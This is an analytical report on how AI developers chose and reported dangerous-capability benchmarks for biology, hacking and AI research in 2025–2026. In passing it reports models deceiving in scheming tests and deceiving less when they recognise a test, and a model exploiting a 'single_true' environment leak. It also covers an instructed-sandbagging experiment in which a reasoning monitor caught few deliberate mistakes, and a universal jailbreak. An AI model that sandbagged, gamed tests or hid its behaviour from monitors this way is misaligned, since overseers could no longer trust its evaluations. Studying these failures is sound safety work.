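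Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, examined GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. For GPT-5 it used 26 tests with more than 180 simulated situations, and found deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3. The tests are designed to provoke deception, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

Apollo also found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested and seemed to deceive less often when it did. This makes any comparison of deception rates uncertain, because a model that is better at recognising tests may look more honest than it is. Models may be especially likely to recognise fixed public questions such as MASK's, since they can encounter them in training.

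Anthropic also had UK AISI test Claude and ran automated audits in which another AI model tried to bring out bad behaviour over many conversations. Google tested whether Gemini could act stealthily and whether it was aware of its situation. It published the methods in a separate research paper and concluded that Gemini had not reached Google's thresholds for this kind of reasoning. Google's tests measure whether a model could get away with deception, while MASK measures how often a model lies, so the results would not be equivalent even on a shared scale.

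### Persuasion

xAI was the only one of the four to report a dedicated persuasion benchmark, and it took that benchmark from a competitor. xAI credited MakeMeSay to OpenAI, which had described it in its card for o1. In this game, one model has to get another to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. The attacker loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

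Grok 4 won 12% of games in which it tried to trick a non-reasoning version of Grok 3 Mini into saying a word. A more suspicious model would be harder to trick, so another company would need to use the same version of Grok 3 Mini to get a comparable score. Tricking a small model in this way is weak evidence that Grok 4 could change a person's political opinions or talk someone out of their money.

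OpenAI's 2023 safety framework graded persuasion as one of four risks, but its GPT-5 card, published 13 days before xAI's, has dangerous capability categories only for biology and chemistry, hacking, and self-improvement. So when xAI adopted OpenAI's test, OpenAI was no longer publishing scores that readers could compare with Grok's. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed harmful manipulation by November 2025 as one of the four risks its framework covered.

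xAI also borrowed a test from Anthropic. It measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, by adding a user's incorrect guess to a question and checking how much the model's accuracy falls. Grok 4 scored 7%. Anthropic had published the test in a research paper, and OpenAI had its own sycophancy test based on conversations like those in ChatGPT.

xAI's reliance on other people's tests may partly reflect how late it produced its card. As Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported, the company launched Grok 4 in July without one. The card is dated 20 August. A company in that position can run a published test much faster than it can design its own, though xAI has not said that this was the reason.

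### Companies with nothing to compare

The Future of Life Institute found no hacking, AI research or deception tests in the documents for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. For Meta's Llama 4, it found a description of hacking tests but nothing on AI research or deception. Meta said it had examined whether the model could automate attacks, find and exploit vulnerabilities, and automate harmful workflows. Meta explained how it chose the challenges but, according to the institute, named no benchmark that another company could run. The institute's "Yes" for Meta on hacking therefore reflects much less detail than its "Yes" for Anthropic or OpenAI, which published task counts and scores.

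The institute's accuracy on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is a reason to trust these entries. But its main mistakes with OpenAI were omissions, and an omission could make a company look as if it had reported nothing. "Not Mentioned" also describes only what a company published. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba may have run tests without publishing the results, and outside researchers could still run public benchmarks such as Cybench on any of these models they had access to.

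## 2026: older tests saturate and new ones replace them

When Meta described its hacking tests for Llama 4, it named no benchmark that a rival could run. For Muse Spark, its flagship model of spring 2026, it reported results on Cybench and OpenAI's MLE-bench. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows the change in its grading sheets, which list the tests that nine companies published. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the sheets omit the summer, when Anthropic and OpenAI replaced most of their hacking tests.

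### The spring cards

The table covers four of the five companies with the most detailed entries. The fifth, xAI, appears with Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Yes | Yes, 350 questions | Yes | Not named |
| LAB-Bench | Not listed | ProtocolQA, rewritten as open-ended | Yes, including Cloning Scenarios | Not named |
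| Public hacking tests | Cybench (35 tasks), CyberGym | CVE-Bench (34 of 40 tasks), capture-the-flag tasks | None listed | Cybench |
| Other hacking tests | Exploits for the Firefox browser | 15 simulated networks, open-ended search for flaws in real software | Two key-skills benchmarks | Real-world challenges, social engineering |
| AI research | In-house suites, staff survey, measure of the pace of progress | MLE-bench (30 competitions), three in-house tests | RE-Bench (five of seven tasks) | MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench |

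The VCT, SecureBio's set of questions about failed virology experiments, was the most widely shared test in the sheets. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all still used it, and xAI had tested Grok 4.1 on its text-only questions.

In the 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute listed a LAB-Bench subset among more than ten biology and chemistry tests for Claude Opus 4. Its entry for Opus 4.7 omits LAB-Bench and lists five kinds of test: red teaming by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, long virology tasks, the VCT, a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, and biological design tasks made with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Anthropic probably dropped LAB-Bench because it had already decided that the model needed at least its third level of safeguards. Another score on general laboratory skills was unlikely to change that decision, and the remaining question was whether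 the model had reached the threshold for novel weapons.

Google seems to have dropped public hacking benchmarks. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed InterCode-CTF and Hack The Box for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for Gemini 3.1 Pro it lists only the 50-task key-skills benchmark and a harder second version with complete multi-stage attacks. The institute has left out tests before, so this list may be incomplete.

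MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, became a shared benchmark for OpenAI and Meta. To limit contamination, Meta removed the competitions from its training data and blocked internet access during the test. Anthropic stopped basing its formal decision about AI research on tasks. It instead asked whether AI progress had sped up to a sustained rate of at least twice the earlier one, and whether the model could replace its researchers. Neither question produces a score that readers could compare with OpenAI's.

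The institute found no tests of dangerous capabilities for DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. Its xAI entry was already out of date, because xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April with sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

### Biology in the autumn cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, includes the VCT with 322 questions in SecureBio's recommended multiple-response format. Astra scored 55.78%, above OpenAI's threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert.

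The card also has SecureBio's own run of the test, so readers can see how far two testers agree on nearly the same model. Three figures result:

- OpenAI's plain score was 55.78%.
- OpenAI also counts refusals as successes, to get an upper bound, and that gave 63.11%.
- SecureBio, which tested a pre-release version, left refused questions out of the count and got 57.8%.

The gap between OpenAI's two figures implies that Astra refused about 7% of the questions. If OpenAI had excluded those, as SecureBio did, its score would have been about 60%. The treatment of refusals affected the score more than the change of tester did. With about 300 questions, the standard error is close to 3 points, so the two testers' results agree.

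Astra scored 41.36% on ProtocolQA, below OpenAI's threshold, which was again 54%. OpenAI now describes that threshold as the 80th-percentile expert's score, but called it the experts' consensus in 2025.

OpenAI was considering retiring two of its four tests for the High threshold, TroubleshootingBench and the private questions on tacit knowledge, because they might be saturated. The VCT is saturated in a weaker sense. Every recent flagship model beats the experts, so the test can no longer show that a model is safe. It can still rank models, because Astra missed more than 40% of the questions.

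For its Critical threshold, OpenAI used tests that are closer to biological design, including one by Dyno Therapeutics. The model receives 5,000 variants of the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, with laboratory measurements of how well each one assembles, and predicts the results for 1,100 others. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results, below OpenAI's preliminary limit of 0.600. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes a test on the same subject. Dyno supplies both companies, so a shared test of novel design may be forming, but the two tests may use different data and scoring.

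OpenAI retired another design test partly because of a leak in the test environment. The model had to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target, without knowing that only one did. Some versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the environment whose name included "single_true".

In the same card, OpenAI used WMDP, the multiple-choice set on hazardous knowledge, in a new way. It told its models to underperform on 400 of the questions, and Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that chose to underperform in secret. Because OpenAI had ordered the underperformance, the result doesn't mean that Astra's real scores are too low, but it makes low scores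 less reassuring.

### How Cybench saturated

Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, saturated within 18 months. In August 2024 the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single attempt. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives later single-attempt results. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 89%, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Mythos Preview, from April, both scored 100%.

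Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure problems, so "100%" overstates what Anthropic established. A model that solved those 35 but failed the other five would score 87.5% on the full set. Either way, the test had stopped separating models.

Mythos Preview was much stronger than Opus 4.6, yet both got full marks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes Anthropic's finding that earlier models could rarely turn a software flaw into full control of a program, while Mythos Preview often could.

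Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview card that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. It still ran the test on Opus 4.7, to compare the two models on the same suite, and reported 96%, four points lower than Opus 4.6. Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking skills during training, but the drop amounts to only about 14 failed attempts out of 350 (ten at each of 35 tasks).

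The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 was four points on Cybench but 20 points on the UK AI Security Institute's harder, expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of those tasks and Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 in June no longer included Cybench. Other companies had used it for longer or in a different way. Meta reported Muse Spark's results for one to 30 attempts and allowed up to 100 guesses at the flag for each task. OpenAI never relied on Cybench and used its own capture-the-flag tasks, which Epoch AI identifies as a filtered subset of the public NYU CTF Bench. GPT-5.5 saturated those tasks in the spring, and OpenAI retired them in September along with CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications.

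Some security specialists had given up on such tests earlier. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes David Slater of Armadin, which sells AI-run security testing, as saying that by late 2025 his company had found the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". He has a commercial interest in better tests, but Anthropic's scores from those months support his claim.

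### CyberGym

CyberGym, which Anthropic ran alongside Cybench, uses real software instead of staged puzzles. It has 1,507 tasks, each about a vulnerability that programmers have since fixed. The model gets a description of the flaw and must write code that crashes the program. Automatic checks run that code on the vulnerable and repaired versions, and the model succeeds only if the first crashes and the second doesn't. This is meant to prove that it used the right flaw.

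Anthropic reported CyberGym results for Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5. Opus 4.6 scored 74%, and Opus 4.7 did about as well. The only other company with a CyberGym result in the institute's sheets is Z.ai, whose GLM-5 scored 43.2%. Z.ai presented the score as evidence of the model's ability and did not connect it to risk.

Epoch AI suspects that the test is close to saturated at a score of 74%. It found that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw. The larger problem is that the instructions do not make it clear that the model must use the flaw described. If a program has two flaws, A and B, and the task is about A, a model that finds B first can crash the program. It still fails the task, because the version with A repaired contains B and crashes too. Frontier models cause some crash in at least 95% of the tasks, according to Anthropic's figures,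 so many of the failures may be successful attacks on the wrong flaw.

Anthropic's list of tests for Claude Opus 5, in July, no longer included CyberGym.

### The replacements

Anthropic and OpenAI moved to some of the same new public tests within a few months of each other. The table shows which ones each company reported.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 (spring) | Claude Sonnet 5 (June) | Claude Opus 5 (July) | GPT-6 Astra (September) |
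|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes | No | No | No |
| CyberGym | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox 147 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OSS-Fuzz | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ExploitBench | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ExploitGym | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| CyScenarioBench | No | No | Yes | Run by Irregular |

Anthropic also reported ExploitBench and ExploitGym for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. OpenAI added two more public tests, SEC-Bench Pro and SRE-Bench.

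ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the code, a short description of the flaw and the fix, and has to build an attack from them. Automatic checks award credit for 16 steps, from reaching the flawed code to running any command the attacker likes. A model that completes the last step gets full marks for that flaw.

OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and counts every step it reached in any of them. Epoch AI averages the attempts when it scores the same test. If a model completes all 16 steps in one attempt and four in each of the others, OpenAI would award 100% for that flaw and Epoch AI 40%.

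Epoch AI listed ExploitBench among the new, unsaturated benchmarks on 11 June. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

Part of this score may come from contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and broke in through that one. OpenAI responded by building a better version of the test in-house, using flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

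ExploitGym is broader and harder. It covers ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and the model gets credit only for running its own code on the target. Astra scored 42.4%, which may be closer to the ceiling than it looks, because the benchmark's makers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws probably allow such an attack. Epoch AI describes a version with 898 flaws, while OpenAI ran an updated version with 869 flaws and no internet access.

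SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, was nearly saturated when it first appeared. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the benchmark's 262 challenges, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Google did not join this convergence. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google used internal tests to measure how well the model, announced on 30 September, finds vulnerabilities. One test covers code in 20 programming languages. In another, by the security company Wiz, the model probes live web systems without seeing their source code, and its results are compared with those of another Google model. Google also published a score on CWE-bench, a public security benchmark, but that benchmark measures how well a model fixes flaws.

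Google's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on each risk in its framework, including testing by outsiders and "additional static evaluations" for weapons. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant, and that Google switched between two older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead.

### Irregular's tests

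Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has come closest to giving rival AI companies a shared hacking test. In its CyScenarioBench, a model must carry out a complete attack, and its score is the share of runs in which it succeeds from start to finish. Epoch AI collected results from several companies' documents and confirmed with Irregular that they were comparable. Google's result had been hard to recognise because Google described the test only as the second version of a third-party benchmark.

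| Model | Developer | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |

The two OpenAI figures come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which is later than Epoch AI's check, so they are comparable with the others only if Irregular kept the test unchanged. Google's model is also older than most of the others. Still, the table ranks four companies' models on one supplier's test. Cybench never provided a reliable ranking across companies because each company chose its own number of attempts.

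Irregular released another benchmark in late June 2026. Axios describes it as a test of whether models can run code on someone else's machine, gain higher access rights and reach a restricted network. This is probably FrontierCyber, which Irregular used on Astra in September. FrontierCyber gives models a security objective on real software or hardware with no planted flaws and no expected route, so a model may have to find a previously unknown vulnerability.

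Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the highest category, so the test is not yet saturated. The difficulty labels may not be fully reliable, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

### Epoch AI's combined index

Epoch AI tried to compensate for the shortage of shared tests by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale, the Cyber-ECI, using a method adapted from its general index of AI capabilities. The sources include system cards, public leaderboards, and the UK institute's charts. Epoch AI had to read the values off the charts.

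On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's lead is uncertain.

The index also cleared up confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Commentators who saw no difference between the companies' models were often looking at results for the early version.

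Epoch AI's index is only as reliable as the scores it combines. Epoch AI adjusted for some known problems with those scores, for example by treating 65% as the maximum on ExploitGym, and found that the exact cap made little difference as long as it was at least 50%. It couldn't confirm the details of one company's private benchmark. It also mixed single attempts with best-of-several results, such as OpenAI's 12 attempts on capture-the-flag tasks. Nearly all the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and only one concerns defence. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so the index provides little information about the skill that worried software companies most that spring.

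### Evaluators that run their own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids many of these problems by giving every model the same tasks itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first is a suite of 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, the hardest meant for experts with ten years' experience. To compare models with older ones, AISI uses 70 of these tasks, allows five attempts at each, and sets the same limit on how much text every model can process.

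The second kind is a simulated network. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with a foothold in a company's network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. It runs each model ten times and reports the average number of steps completed, so partial progress counts. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system.

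Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", and GPT-5.5 was the second, in two of ten attempts. No model had finished "Cooling Tower" when GPT-5.5 came out, but the April version of Mythos Preview later finished it in three of ten attempts. The best models were therefore close to the ceiling on both simulations, which could still distinguish a model that succeeds occasionally from one that succeeds every time.

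AISI also tests models from companies that publish no test results of their own. The Future of Life Institute found no dangerous capability tests for DeepSeek V4, but AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI concluded that the best open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

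AISI trusts its network results less than its short-task results because it has few networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task. It did not tune its set-up for the open models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The networks also have no active defenders, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

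METR's time horizon measures a model's ability to work alone. It is the length of task, based on how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR plots models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, on one chart. In May 2026 it added an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so it could tell that a model had passed that point but not by how much.

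SecureBio plays a similar role in biology. It tested Astra on the VCT, a second version of the VCT, tests on human pathogens and several agent tasks, and could compare the results with those of earlier models it had tested in the same way.

These evaluators depend on what a developer lets them test, and when. After six hours of expert work on GPT-5.5, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a prompt technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI also had too little time to complete its agent tests when it examined whether Astra could evade monitoring. Capability results from a pre-release version usually apply fairly well to the released one, but safeguard results apply much less well because a developer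 can change safeguards in the last few days before release.

### A classified benchmark and a joint one

In the summer of 2026 the US government was preparing its own tests. Federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most capable models, according to Axios, and the *Financial Times* expected the standards sooner. On 30 September, Google said it was "actively engaged in the U.S. government's voluntary process for pre-release model access", as quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. This shows that the government could see a model early, but not that a classified benchmark was in use or that the agencies had met their deadline. A classified benchmark could let officials compare companies directly, but it would help readers of system cards only if the agencies published the results.

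At about the same time, Anthropic said it was creating a standard benchmark for jailbreaks with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. It made the announcement when Claude Fable 5 returned from a suspension that the US Commerce Department had ordered within days of the model's June release, citing national security. The benchmark would measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, whereas most existing tests measure whether one is possible. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem would therefore count for much less than one that produces working malware.

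Such a test would compare companies' safeguards, which the shared capability benchmarks do not measure. The autumn documents suggest that developers agreed on the idea before they had a common test. Google's report on Argon has a section on how Google evaluates jailbreak severity. OpenAI, which Axios does not name among the partners, also graded answers by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request, but it used attacks generated by its own models. Neither document shows that the joint benchmark was ready.

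### What the reporting laws ask for

The Future of Life Institute's sheets also summarise the rules for this kind of testing, and none of the provisions they list names a benchmark.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes nearest to a technical standard. Companies that sign it agree to run model evaluations that are valid, reproducible and at least "state-of-the-art". The Code lists question sets, benchmarks, red teaming and trials with people as examples of suitable methods, and it asks for open-ended testing as well. Signatories must also make a serious effort to draw out a model's full abilities, with the tools and computing power a likely attacker would have. A company that relied only on a saturated benchmark would struggle to meet this standard, but two companies could meet it with entirely different tests.

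California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern disclosure, and the institute summarises their requirements together. Before or when a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it has to publish summaries of four things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps it took to follow the framework.

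Because the duty refers to each company's own framework, a developer complies by reporting the tests its framework calls for. The laws make it harder to release a model with no safety document, as xAI did with Grok 4 in July 2025, but they do not require Anthropic and OpenAI to run the same test or to count attempts and refusals in the same way.

China has no binding national rule on frontier AI risks, according to the institute. A draft standard from Shanghai lists capabilities that developers should look for, including help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Its detailed testing requirements are narrower and focus on cyberattacks, such as writing malicious code and phishing emails. Under the draft, developers should document their methods and analyse their false positives and false negatives, but the institute's summary of these requirements mentions no particular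 benchmark.

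## Why these tests were adopted and others were not

The reporting laws let developers choose which benchmarks to use, and developers have published few reasons for their choices. They may have adopted a test because it was free to download, outsiders recommended it, a rival had already reported it, or a government had used it. There is also some evidence for two other reasons: some test makers gave their questions directly to developers, and at least one company wrote particular benchmarks into its safety framework.

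Developers occasionally explain their choice of tests. Sometimes a document shows only a link, for example when a company's figure matches one in an earlier government report. For the other tests, the only evidence is dates.

### Free tests

WMDP, LAB-Bench and Cybench are free to download, and all three appear in several companies' system cards. In its August 2025 safety framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it used public benchmarks "to transparently measure our models' safety properties". Convenience probably mattered too. For Grok 4, xAI ran Cybench in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, so it did not have to build all of its own tools.

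The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) spread more widely than any of them, although SecureBio restricts access to it. xAI even listed it among its "public benchmarks". Asking for access is a small obstacle for a large AI company.

Many free tests were used by only one company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists nine public benchmarks that its members had cited in system cards and technical reports on hacking risk. Amazon, Anthropic and Meta had cited Cybench, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had cited SWE-bench Verified. Each of the other seven was cited by only one member, which in three cases was Amazon. That share, 78%, is higher than the 63% that Baack and colleagues found for benchmarks in general, but with only nine tests the difference means little.

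The Forum's appendix also covers public tests that are missing from the list:

- 3CB, from 2024, tests how well AI agents carry out offensive hacking.
- RedCode, also from 2024, tests whether coding agents will write or run risky code.
- OCCULT, from 2025, tests models' knowledge of offensive cyber operations.

The Forum calls its list incomplete, so a company may have used one of these tests. NYU CTF Bench is also missing from the list, yet Epoch AI found that OpenAI's capture-the-flag tasks were a filtered subset of that benchmark. At most, one can conclude that no Forum member is known to have reported these three tests by name.

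3CB is the most useful of them for testing the explanation because it covers similar skills to Cybench and came out two months later, in October 2024. Both were public, so availability can't explain why several companies ran Cybench and none is known to have run 3CB. But the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) had chosen Cybench for its test of Claude that autumn, and Cybench's tasks came from professional competitions that supplied human solve times. This one comparison can't show which of these advantages mattered.

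### What outsiders advised

METR and the Frontier Model Forum both suggested benchmarks by name, but neither instructed the leading companies to use them. METR's most specific advice is in its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a policy template for developers whose models are well behind the best. A company using the template fills in a maximum score for each benchmark. As long as its models stay below every maximum and it hasn't specially trained them on biological data, it needs to run only these benchmarks. Once a model exceeds a maximum, the company must begin full testing for dangerous capabilities.

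As examples, METR suggested ProtocolQA (part of LAB-Bench) and BioLP-bench for weapons. For hacking, it suggested the vulnerability benchmark eyeballvul, with Cybench as an alternative. For AI research, it suggested the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with RE-Bench or a smaller version of MLE-bench as alternatives.

For companies at the frontier, METR named no benchmarks and only described kinds of test, such as having non-experts do safe tasks that resemble weapons work, with and without the model's help. METR therefore wrote its list of tests for companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

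The template has no date, but it cites a paper from December 2024. US AISI had already run LAB-Bench and Cybench by then. The template closely resembles the draft safety framework that xAI (2025) published in February 2025. Both leave the limits open and put reference scores beside them, and both use ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench with the same human scores. The matching scores are weak evidence of a connection, because they come from the benchmarks' own papers. The shared choice of BioLP-bench is better evidence, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not report it in their main 2025 cards. But either document could have influenced the other, or both could have followed another source.

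*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a Frontier Model Forum report, called LAB-Bench, WMDP and SWE-bench "commonly used". It described the practice of the Forum's members and cited system cards from early 2025, so it came too late to influence the earliest adopters. It also recommended choosing benchmarks whose scores track a model's broader abilities, distinguish between the best models, and don't depend on how the tester words the prompt. WMDP's biology questions already distinguished poorly between models because GPT-4 had scored so highly on them. The Forum probably had more influence by distributing the VCT than by writing about benchmarks.

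xAI is the one developer known to have linked a particular test to outside advice. In the December 2025 version of its framework, xAI (2025) wrote that it drew on standards from NIST (the US standards agency) and ISO (the international one) and on practices from the Forum. It said it integrated these into its benchmarks, "e.g., aligning WMDP with biosecurity consensus". It is unclear what this involved, since WMDP is a fixed set of questions.

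Some recommended tests were not widely adopted. METR's first suggestion for testing hacking ability, eyeballvul, is missing from both the Forum's list and xAI's framework. Outsiders recommended InterCode-CTF alongside Cybench in 2024, but Google is the only main developer known to have reported InterCode-CTF results.

### Following rivals

A test's reputation among researchers can't explain its first uses. US AISI ran LAB-Bench and Cybench within about three months of their release, and OpenAI reported a VCT score before SecureBio had published its recommended method. Few papers could have cited these tests by then. Citation counts would also be a poor guide for WMDP, because it is widely used in unlearning research.

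Rivals' choices could still influence companies that started later, and xAI is the clearest case. xAI credited OpenAI and Anthropic for two of the tests in its Grok 4 card. By the summer of 2026 it had borrowed more. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes CyberGym, which Anthropic had reported since 2025, and "ProtocolQA Open-Ended", which uses the open-ended format that OpenAI had introduced. For Grok 4.6, in August, xAI added CVE-Bench, which OpenAI had run on GPT-5.5.

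The Grok 4.6 card also cites two system cards from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. They appear between CyberGym and CVE-Bench in the reference list, so xAI probably compared its hacking results with theirs. No other card in the record comes closer to justifying a test by a rival's use of it. But the card doesn't state this as a reason, and xAI could have chosen the tests first and looked up its rivals' scores afterwards.

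xAI picked up these hacking tests as other companies were leaving them. Anthropic had dropped CyberGym by July, and OpenAI retired CVE-Bench in September. A company that follows its rivals with a delay of several months may therefore share a test with them only briefly.

Companies also did not adopt some of their rivals' prominent tests. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, Google and xAI reported none of OpenAI's public AI research benchmarks for their main models.

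### Government use

The case for government influence is strongest for Cybench. One piece of evidence is the 35% reference score in xAI's February 2025 draft, which counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. US AISI also allowed ten attempts, and the best comparison model in its December 2024 report solved 35% of the tasks, whereas Stanford's main results came from single attempts.

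xAI seems to have taken its figure from the government's tests, directly or through someone else, although it cited only Stanford's paper. The match is imperfect. xAI called 35% the leading performance as of 2024, but o1 had reached 45% in the same December report. xAI may have used an earlier source.

OpenAI is the main counterexample. US AISI ran Cybench on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only Anthropic went on to report it. OpenAI kept its own hacking tasks, on which it already had results for earlier models. Switching would have interrupted that record of progress, which may be why OpenAI didn't switch, though it hasn't said so.

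The same institute also ran MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning tasks, on both companies' models, but neither company reported it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5. WMDP and the VCT spread although neither joint government test included them, so government use was neither necessary nor sufficient for a benchmark to spread.

Governments also influenced testing by supplying tools. xAI used Inspect for Cybench, and it tested whether Grok 4 would carry out the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, which the UK institute helped write. AgentHarm measures willingness to cause harm rather than ability, so it doesn't explain the spread of dangerous capability tests. But it shows that a government institute could get a test into a company's card by building and releasing it.

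### Tests that came from their makers

Direct supply best explains the early spread of the VCT. Reed and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google both used an early set of questions, so both must have obtained the test before SecureBio finished it. In its February 2025 draft, two months before OpenAI's o3 card, xAI already listed the expert virologists' average of 22.1% and a best model score of 35.4% as of January. SecureBio or one of its partners had probably shared these results in advance.

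SecureBio also ran tests for OpenAI and wrote virology tasks for Anthropic. According to xAI, SecureBio, NIST, the research organisation RAND and the engineering biology consortium EBRC helped identify the steps in weapons development where Grok should refuse to help. SecureBio also helped xAI write a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. A company that already works with a test's maker can get the questions, ask how to run them and trust that few outsiders have seen them. An open benchmark offers only the questions, which may already be in the model's training data.

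No company has said that it ran the VCT because SecureBio offered it. The early question set shows how companies got the test, but their reason for running it is an inference.

A supplier creates a shared benchmark only if it gives several companies the same test and they report it under a recognisable name. Deloitte wrote its weapons questions for Anthropic, and no rival is known to have them. Irregular supplied hacking tasks to several rivals in 2025, but outsiders couldn't tell which tasks overlapped. WMDP, LAB-Bench and Cybench didn't need a supplier because developers could download them.

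### Safety frameworks

Most companies define their thresholds in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks and singles out those of xAI and Magic, a coding-model company, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. If frameworks determined which tests companies ran, xAI should be the clearest example.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI listed benchmarks with example limits that it planned to finalise later. In August, it published scores for Grok 4, measured without safeguards.

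| Benchmark | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4, developer version |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 60% |
| WMDP, biology | 65% | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | Not reported |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 47% |
| Cybench | 30% | 43% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 50% | 79% |

Grok 4 exceeded every example limit for which xAI reported a score. This wasn't a breach, because the limits were only examples and xAI planned to apply them to future models. They may also have been meant for a model with safeguards on, since xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if the model's scores stayed within the limits. But a company that had adopted these numbers as limits on a model's ability without safeguards could not have released Grok 4.

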